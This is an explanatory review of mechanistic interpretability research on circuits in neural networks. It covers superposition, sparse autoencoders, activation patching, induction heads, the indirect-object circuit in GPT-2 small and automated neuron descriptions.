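# Explaining groups of neural network components that work together

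## What a circuit is, and what it means to explain one

A neural network is a computer program whose developers choose a layout and a training procedure. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its job well. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network takes to get from input to output, and in most cases nobody knows them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four current uses of the term, the broadest of which covers all research on interpreting AI. Work on circuits mostly fits the strictest use, which requires identifying causes inside the network.

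In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) compare explaining a neural network to reverse engineering an engine: researchers take it apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test them. Researchers can do this for one part at a time. A circuit, though, is a set of parts that jointly produce one behaviour, so explaining it means saying what each part contributes and how the contributions combine.

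### The transformer as a graph

Most of this research is about transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token.

For each token of the text the model first looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

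$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $f_i^{l}$ is what its MLP layer adds. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step.) The numbers that the network computes on a given input are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed.

Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For token $i$, a head assigns a weight to each token up to and including $i$, takes the weighted sum of projections of their vectors, and adds a projection of the result to the vector of token $i$. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. The intermediate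 numbers are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the vector.

Each component adds its output to a shared vector, so the vector at any point is the sum of the starting vector and all the outputs so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can study each head separately. A head in layer 9 reads a sum that includes the output of each head in layer 2, so a researcher can ask how much any one of those outputs mattered. Multiplying the earlier component's output matrix by the later component's input matrix gives the direct weights between them.

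This turns the network into a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An arrow runs from A to B if B reads a stream that A has already written to, so arrows only run forward. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small, has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, with more than 11,000 arrows between them. The whole graph is a complete causal account of the model's output, but it is too large to be useful as an explanation.

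### Neurons, features and superposition

Neurons, heads and MLP layers are components, parts of a network that someone can study alone. The architecture defines them, which is convenient, but a component often doesn't represent a single thing. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads.

One response is to stop treating the neuron as the natural unit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a network's activations as built from features, each of which is a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector contains $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are their directions. A neuron that responds to exactly one property is the special case in which a feature's direction lies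 along one axis. Features are harder to define, and they considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad. The second, any property that people can understand, is too narrow, since a network might use a property that people don't yet understand. They leaned towards the third, any property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron, while admitting that it is slightly circular.

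The superposition hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why neurons are polysemantic. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, if some interference between them is tolerable. This works best when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

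They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The counting argument is less open to doubt. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far more features than neurons, but far fewer active features than neurons. Because there are more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle means that each feature can't have its own neuron.

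If features are hidden in this way, something has to pull them out. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first one's activations as a short sum. In the version that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used, an activation vector $x$ becomes

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is what the autoencoder failed to capture. Training penalises both the error and the total activity, and the activity penalty pushes most of the $f_i(x)$ to zero. Marks and colleagues gave their dictionary 64 times as many features as the vector had entries, and the errors still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. So a feature isn't part of the network in the way a head is. *The Quest for the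 Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one of the main trade-offs in choosing a unit of analysis, because directions are often easier to interpret than neurons but finding them takes machinery that the original model does not contain.

### Which parts matter, and what they do

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation whose parts jointly produce a given behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) add that, in practice, the subgraph should be sparse and should recover a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They acknowledge that the result depends on how one draws the graph, picks the edges and measures success. The nodes can be attention heads and MLP layers, or finer units such as the features in the 2025 attribution graphs.

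Studying a circuit involves two jobs, which the literature often mentions together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes circuit research as localising the circuit and interpreting it as an algorithm that people can understand. Localisation produces a list of components and connections, while explanation produces a description in words. The system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) only explains circuits. It takes a circuit that somebody has already located, together with 20 prompts, and returns groups of components with a description of what each group does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) observes that software now does much of the locating, while explaining remains largely manual.

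Khan and colleagues also give a good small example of why the parts of a circuit need to be explained together. It is a two-layer transformer that reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It was trained to align with a human-written program, so the right explanation is known. Two components compute this fraction.

| Letter read | c | x | a |
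|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer: is this letter "x"? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention head: average of the flags so far | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Taken separately, the MLP layer detects the letter "x", and the head averages whatever it finds at the positions up to the current one. Both descriptions are true, but they don't explain the running fraction without the connection between the two components, which is that the head averages *the flags that the MLP layer wrote*.

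The same example shows the difference between what activates a component and its functional role. The letter "x" activates the MLP layer in this model, and it would also do so in a model that used the flag to delete every "x" or to stop at the first one. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the layer would describe it the same way in all three cases.

### Removing parts and swapping them

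To test whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it while the model runs. The simplest method is ablation, which replaces the component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider using the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations.

For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The best-known circuit that researchers have worked out by hand performs this task. A convenient score is the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the intact model scores 3, and replacing one head's output with its average lowers the score to 2. The head matters, but we can't tell from this ablation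 what it does. It might help pick out the right name, or it might only help determine that the next word should be a name.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with one from a different, carefully chosen input. It takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set them out:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The logit difference is 3.
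2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which "Mary gave a drink to" replaces "John gave a drink to". "John" is now the right answer, and the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" comes out at −1.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the output saved from the clean run. The logit difference rises to 1.

The usual way to report the result is as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

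$$\frac{1-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

The head restores half of the effect, but that doesn't mean it does half of the work, because the effects of separate heads need not add up to 1. The result also depends on whether the patch restores a clean activation or corrupts it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the prompt is random words, restoring the head's clean output does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back. If the prompt is clean, corrupting either the head or the neuron destroys the answer. Restoring a part tests whether it is sufficient, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. When two parts can stand in for each other, restoring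 either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has no effect.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. In both sentences about the store, the next word should be a name, so a head that only signals "a name comes next" has nearly the same output in both, and swapping it changes little. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but it is misleading to treat the result as the whole mechanism. The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping names with adding random noise to the repeated name, on this same task in GPT-2 small, and the two methods identified different sets of heads.

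### How much of the behaviour a circuit covers

Patching heads one by one yields candidates. To check the candidates as a group, researchers ablate everything *outside* the proposed circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. The standard measure is faithfulness. Marks and colleagues define it as follows, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopt the same ratio:

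$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

$F(C)$ is the score with only the circuit left running, $F(M)$ is the score of the whole model, and $F(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component ablated. Subtracting $F(\varnothing)$ avoids crediting the circuit with what the model would output anyway. With invented scores of 2.6 for the circuit, 3 for the model and −1 for the fully ablated model, faithfulness is (2.6 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.9. A value of 0 means the circuit scores the same as the fully ablated model, and 1 means it scores the same as the whole model.

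Higher faithfulness is not always better. Some components push towards the wrong answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. A score of 3.4, for example, would give a faithfulness of 1.1. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for two aims: finding the parts that help with a task, and reproducing what the model does, including its errors. A value of 1.1 is a good result for the first aim but a small failure for the second.

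Faithfulness can also be high when components outside the circuit can produce the behaviour without it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports completeness, which is the same ratio measured with the circuit ablated and everything else left running. The ideal is 0. If the rest of the model still scored 1 in the invented example, completeness would be (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The components outside the circuit could then restore half of the behaviour on their own, even though the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9.

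Both measures depend on which parts are in the circuit and require no account of what those parts do, so a subgraph of forty heads could score 0.9 with no one able to say how it works. Testing an explanation requires an experiment whose result the explanation predicts. In the model that computes fractions, an AI agent built by Khan and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's output at an "x" with its output at another letter. If the layer is an "x" detector, the model should then behave as if the "x" were not there. It did so almost entirely, with a normalised effect of about 0.97, and 0.99 for the reverse swap.

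That supports the sentence about the MLP layer. Testing the sentence about the connection requires path patching, a variant described by Heimersheim and Nanda in which a patch reaches only one chosen downstream component. If the flags affect the fractions only through the head's averaging, changing them on the path into that head alone should shift the fractions as much as changing them everywhere. A smaller shift would mean that the MLP layer also affects the output by another route that the explanation omits.

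## Circuits read by hand, 2020 to 2022

Research on circuits began with image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, that weights connect features into circuits people can study and understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality. They presented these claims as speculation and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which held up and one of which was badly wrong.

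### Reading weights as an algorithm

A neuron in InceptionV1 computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons over a small patch of the image, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The weights from one neuron to another form a small grid, for example 5 by 5, with one weight for each position in the patch. When the earlier neuron fires at a position, it excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

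Interpreting these grids requires knowing what the neurons at both ends detect. For example, one neuron in a middle-to-late layer responds to cars. Earlier neurons respond to car windows and to wheels, and the weights from them favour windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom. The car detector can therefore be explained as looking for windows above wheels. This explanation, unlike the label "car detector" alone, implies that the neuron should respond less when the same parts are in the wrong places.

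Surprisingly, the next layer has no dedicated car detector. The car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for this network.

The researchers had tested their account of another circuit much more rigorously. Curve detectors are neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation, and they draw mainly on simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights between an early and a later detector of the same orientation lie along a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short stretches of curve along it. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights at those points. The researchers used this account to set all the weights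 of a replacement by hand, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. This is good evidence that the account gets the main mechanism right, though the originals also have many smaller weights that nobody could explain.

Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in three other image networks but had not compared circuits systematically. They also described an obstacle to the whole programme. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't consider separately.

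### Two heads that continue a pattern

InceptionV1 has no counterpart to attention heads, so researchers needed a new method to study language models. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues started with the smallest transformers they could learn from, which had one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers.

They split the work of a head into two parts. The first determines where the head attends. The head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it could attend to, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention its token gets. The second part uses a separate pair of matrices, which determine what the head copies from the tokens it attends to (their values) and what it writes to the residual stream.

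In a one-layer model, a head can do little more than learn triples of tokens. For example, a head can raise the logit for "mind" when the current word is "in" and "keep" appeared earlier. But a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay", because it stores where to attend separately from what to predict.

Two layers make a better algorithm possible, which completes A B … A with B whatever A and B are. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where A is "cat" and B is "sat":

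1. At "sat", a head in the first layer attends one token back and writes into the stream that the previous word was "cat". This is a previous-token head.
2. At the second "cat", a head in the second layer forms a query for "cat". Its keys include what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "sat" matches.
3. The second-layer head attends to "sat", copies it and raises its logit. This is an induction head.

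In symbols, the induction head's attention score from the current token $i$ to an earlier token $j$ contains a term of the form

$$e_i^{\top} W e_{j-1}$$

where $e_i$ is the starting vector of token $i$, $e_{j-1}$ is that of the token just before $j$, and $W$ combines weights from both heads. If $W$ gives a high value when its two inputs are the same token, the induction head attends to tokens that *followed* an earlier copy of the current one.

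Neither head can predict "sat" alone. At the second "cat", the previous-token head attends to "The", which gives no information about what followed the first "cat". Without that head's output, the vector at "sat" doesn't record that "cat" came before it, so the induction head's query for "cat" has nothing there to match. A single head could still learn during training that "sat" often follows "cat", but that wouldn't help with a pair of words that never appeared together in training.

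Someone who studied only the previous-token head might see that it attends one token back but could easily miss that it provides the information the induction head searches for.

To test the account, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which word follows which are useless. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The account later needed correcting because a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. The two-head circuit is the minimal version of the mechanism, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

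Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then asked how much induction heads matter in ordinary language models. Tracing the weights through many layers and MLPs was too hard, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of heads. Induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models without MLP layers, ablations gave strong evidence that induction heads cause most of this ability. For large models, the evidence that they account for *most* of it was only correlational.

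### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Later in 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried to explain a complete behaviour in an existing language model. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, uses the example task from the previous section: completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one left over.

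They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Their explanation groups 26 attention heads into seven classes. The table lists them roughly in the order information flows. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

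| Class | Heads | Acts at | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and also signal where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
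| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Contribute little until someone ablates the name movers |

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues found these heads in reverse, starting at the output and asking at each stage which earlier heads fed the ones they had just found. Ordinary activation patching can't answer this, because a change to one head spreads through every later head that reads from it. They designed path patching to isolate the direct connection from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver. The receiver is either the final logits or the query, key or value input of later heads. The method has five steps:

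1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Set up another run on the original prompt, with every head's output fixed at its original value. The sender is the one exception and gets its value from the copy.
3. Carry out this run, letting the MLP layers recompute.
4. Record the input that the receiver would get. The other heads are fixed, so the sender's change can't have travelled through them.
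5. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver's input overwritten by the recorded one, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

If the connection matters, the logit difference falls. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

With the logits as receiver, only a few heads had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and all three attended mostly to "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vectors of various names and passed each one through a head's value and output matrices, as if the head had attended only to that name. The name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. It is unclear why a model would have heads that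 work against the right answer, but Wang and colleagues speculated that they limit the penalty in training when the model is confidently wrong.

The next receiver was the name movers' queries, which led to the four S-inhibition heads. Patching these made the name movers attend more to "John". The researchers then built prompts that changed the identity of the repeated name or its position separately, and found that the S-inhibition heads carry both kinds of information. A simple formula predicted the logit difference, with an average error of 7% of its normal value:

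$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it points to the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the swapped name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.3 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model's output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the effect of the identity signal, so the heads mainly pass on where the repeated name is rather than which name it is.

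The pointer comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position information in their output produced at least 88% of the drop that came from altering the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the names but keeping the positions produced less than 8%. The induction heads were unexpected because at the second "John" they would usually promote "went", the word that followed the first "John", which doesn't help with this task. The circuit instead uses their output to locate the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

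### Backup heads and three tests

Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although the researchers had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads that had contributed little before the ablation now wrote the answer, and the negative name movers opposed it less strongly. The researchers classed eight heads as backup name movers because their effect passed a 2% threshold, which the researchers called arbitrary, and they belonged to no other class. Only four of the eight closely resemble the ordinary name movers. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy, may explain the backup heads, but the researchers didn't test this.

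Because of the backup heads, ablation can be seriously misleading. The 5% drop alone would make the name movers look almost irrelevant, although they do most of the name-copying in the intact model. Wang and colleagues therefore set three tests for the circuit as a whole. The tests use $F(M)$, the average logit difference of the full model; $F(C)$, the average logit difference of the circuit with all other heads ablated; and $C \setminus K$, the circuit without a set of heads $K$. For ablations, they used average activations from the prompts with three unrelated names. Averages from the task's own prompts would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which the circuit has to detect.

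**Faithfulness** asked whether the circuit performs as well as the model. The gap between $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full logit difference. (This measure is simpler than the ratio that later studies use.)

**Completeness** asked whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that do the same job, so the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The test requires

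$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for *every* set $K$ of heads in the circuit. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only sample. Random sets gave small gaps, and so did removing whole classes. Then they built sets one head at a time, choosing heads to make the gap as large as possible, and it reached 3.09, nearly the whole of the original 3.56. The circuit failed. The offending sets mixed heads from several classes (one contained 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9), so the failure gave no clear hint about what was missing.

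The **minimality** test checked whether every head is needed. A head passes if, for some set $K$, removing the head from $C \setminus K$ makes a clear difference. All 26 heads passed, but a small effect was enough. With the name movers, negative name movers and other backup heads gone, removing head 9.0 or 11.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the original difference.

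A comparison circuit with roughly half as many heads was about as faithful, but it left out the backup and negative heads and failed even the easier completeness checks. So high faithfulness did not identify a unique circuit, and later studies found that several different circuits can perform the same task.

### What the explanations were worth, and what they cost

The explanation of the IOI circuit predicted a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added text alone didn't cause the errors. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test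 without knowing the circuit. Still, it tested what the heads do, which a faithfulness score can't.

The explanation left out large parts of the model. The 26 heads ran with all the MLP layers in place. Ablating most of those layers one at a time had little effect, but ablating all the layers after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so they do something essential that the circuit doesn't describe. Elhage and colleagues also left out MLP layers entirely, which make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

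The tasks also suited this kind of analysis. Wang and colleagues picked IOI partly because a short, understandable rule solves it. No such rule is known for most of what a language model does, so success on these tasks is weak evidence about the rest of its behaviour. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) later used the same task in the same model, because success is easy to score and researchers can compare their findings with the known circuit. The circuit is now so familiar that GPT-5 described its name movers and S-inhibition heads in a response printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

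This work took a great deal of skilled labour. Olah and colleagues based their claims on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, and thought they had understood only a small part of one vision model. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads because they lacked time. They explained one sentence pattern in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that was then three years old. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, they found that some of the heads writing directly to the output didn't attend to either name in the sentence.

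## Why most explanations came to describe single components, 2022 to 2025

Wang and colleagues had shown that people can explain a circuit by hand, at a high cost per circuit. Over the next three years, most research that put explanations into words dealt with something smaller. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, surveyed this research and listed 16 studies that describe parts of language models. Sorted by what they describe, the studies break down as follows:

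| What the study describes | Studies | Who writes the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 | Language models |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 8 | Language models |
| Both neurons and features | 2 | Language models |
| Attention heads | 2 | Language models |
| Circuits | 2 | People |

Twelve of the 16 entries deal with neurons or features. The two entries on circuits cover the indirect-object circuit and the feature circuits of Marks and colleagues. Feldhus and Kopf considered it an open challenge to describe arbitrary circuits fully automatically.

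Their survey covers only methods that produce text and leaves out work that finds a circuit and presents it as a graph, so the count doesn't measure how much effort went into circuits overall. One of the attention-head studies is also hard to classify as explaining either single components or a circuit. It starts from a neuron that predicts a particular token, traces which heads activate it, and has GPT-4 explain those heads.

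### Describe, simulate, score

Automatic descriptions of neurons in image models existed by 2022. The method that spread through language-model research came a year later from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 family. *Circuit Insights* (2025) credits this pipeline as the basis of most later work on automated interpretability. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the details:

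1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the 20 texts that activate it most.
2. Show GPT-4 those texts with the activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to. One such description reads "mentions of pizza and related food items".
3. Give the description alone to a second model, the simulator, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some sample passages.
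4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If $s_t$ is the simulated activation at token $t$, $a_t$ is the real one, and bars mark averages, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample of passages would give the simulator little to predict. For this reason, half of the scoring passages in the common version of the test are chosen because they activate the neuron strongly.

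The project mostly failed to explain GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger models. But the procedure needed no human judgement for any individual neuron, and it could be applied to anything whose activation is a single number.

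### The same pipeline, applied to features

Superposition could explain the low scores, since no short description fits a polysemantic neuron. Bills and colleagues searched for better directions by adjusting a direction in activation space until GPT-4 could explain it well. In layer 10, the directions they found had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since they had selected the directions for high scores.

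Sparse autoencoders find directions without using the score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied OpenAI's method of describing and scoring neurons, unchanged, to these features. On average, the features scored well above the network's own axes, random directions and directions from two older statistical methods. The advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer. Individual scores were often modest. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

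Switching to features also created far more things to describe, because one dictionary can hold over a hundred thousand features and a model needs several dictionaries. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) cut the cost of writing descriptions to about $200 per million features by using an open model. They also replaced the simulator with easier tests. They reasoned that a feature is inactive on almost all text, so a good description mainly has to predict whether it fires. In detection, a judge model reads whole passages and picks out those that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether those are the words that activate the feature. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, estimated in July 2024 that simulating a million features with a small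 commercial model would cost $4,700, compared with $125 for detection or fuzzing.

SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, adopted a yes-or-no score of this kind. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes it as the share of passages for which the judge correctly says whether the feature fires. By late 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for exploring models, let users search across 50 million features and other vectors. This growth continued despite negative results on the features' practical usefulness. Some researchers have since returned to neurons.

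### Why circuits didn't get the same treatment

A catalogue of neurons has an obvious list of entries because each neuron has a fixed position in the model. Layer 10, neuron 42 of GPT-2 XL is the same neuron whatever text the model reads. A circuit, however, exists only relative to a behaviour, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that a researcher has to define a task and assemble a dataset before searching for one. They also cite evidence that a circuit can match the full model well on average over the dataset but badly on individual prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes most discovery methods as even narrower, since they identify the computation behind one specific token.

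Features are less fixed than neurons, though, because which features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chats have one. The description of a fixed component can also change with the data. People who labelled directions in BERT, an older language model, saw dramatically different meanings in the same direction when its top examples came from a different dataset. And in one dictionary that Paulo and colleagues examined, 15% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so an explainer would have no examples from which to describe them. Components are easier to list than circuits, but their descriptions also depend on the choice of data.

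The best-supported practical advantage of describing single neurons is that nobody needs to understand one before describing another, so a laboratory can run 300,000 descriptions at the same time. Wang and colleagues had to work in sequence because they used each group of heads they found to decide where to look next. Sharkey and colleagues call describing a circuit's parts less formulaic than the steps before it. Researchers guess what a part does, design an experiment to test the guess, and repeat. No one had turned this process into a standard procedure.

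The $200 covers only writing the descriptions. Researchers first have to train the autoencoders, usually one for each layer, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists this cost as a major barrier that can restrict researchers to a few layers or models. Also, because the parallel process handles each component separately, it can't describe how two components interact.

Researchers could also score each description of a single component, which let them compare explainers or dictionaries without reading the output. Circuit explanations had no such score, because faithfulness doesn't depend on the written explanation. However, there is good evidence that the score for components often doesn't measure the right thing.

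### An audit of the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in the released data with a score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they wrote sentences containing words that its description covers and collected other sentences in which the neuron fires. The neurons fired on only 64% of the inputs that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only half of the inputs on which the neurons fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

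They explain how a bad description can score so well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000 and 2001". The test uses five passages with top activations, all of which contain "2000", and five random ones. The error shows up only if a random passage happens to contain "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all passages do, the chance of that is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

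If we assume, for illustration, a figure of one passage in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5%, so a description that is wrong about half of the words it names would get a perfect score 99.5% of the time. Low scores are still informative, because a description that can't predict the strongest activations has missed something. But people rely on high scores, which a description can get despite such errors.

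Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses a neuron in the way its description suggests. For example, if certain neurons carry the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then giving them the values they have when the prompt contains 2000 should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ran tests of this kind on numbers, verbs, times and places, changing larger and larger groups of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 scores. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons that the researchers chose by directly measuring how well their activations tracked the relevant words did far better, so the descriptions had missed neurons that mattered.

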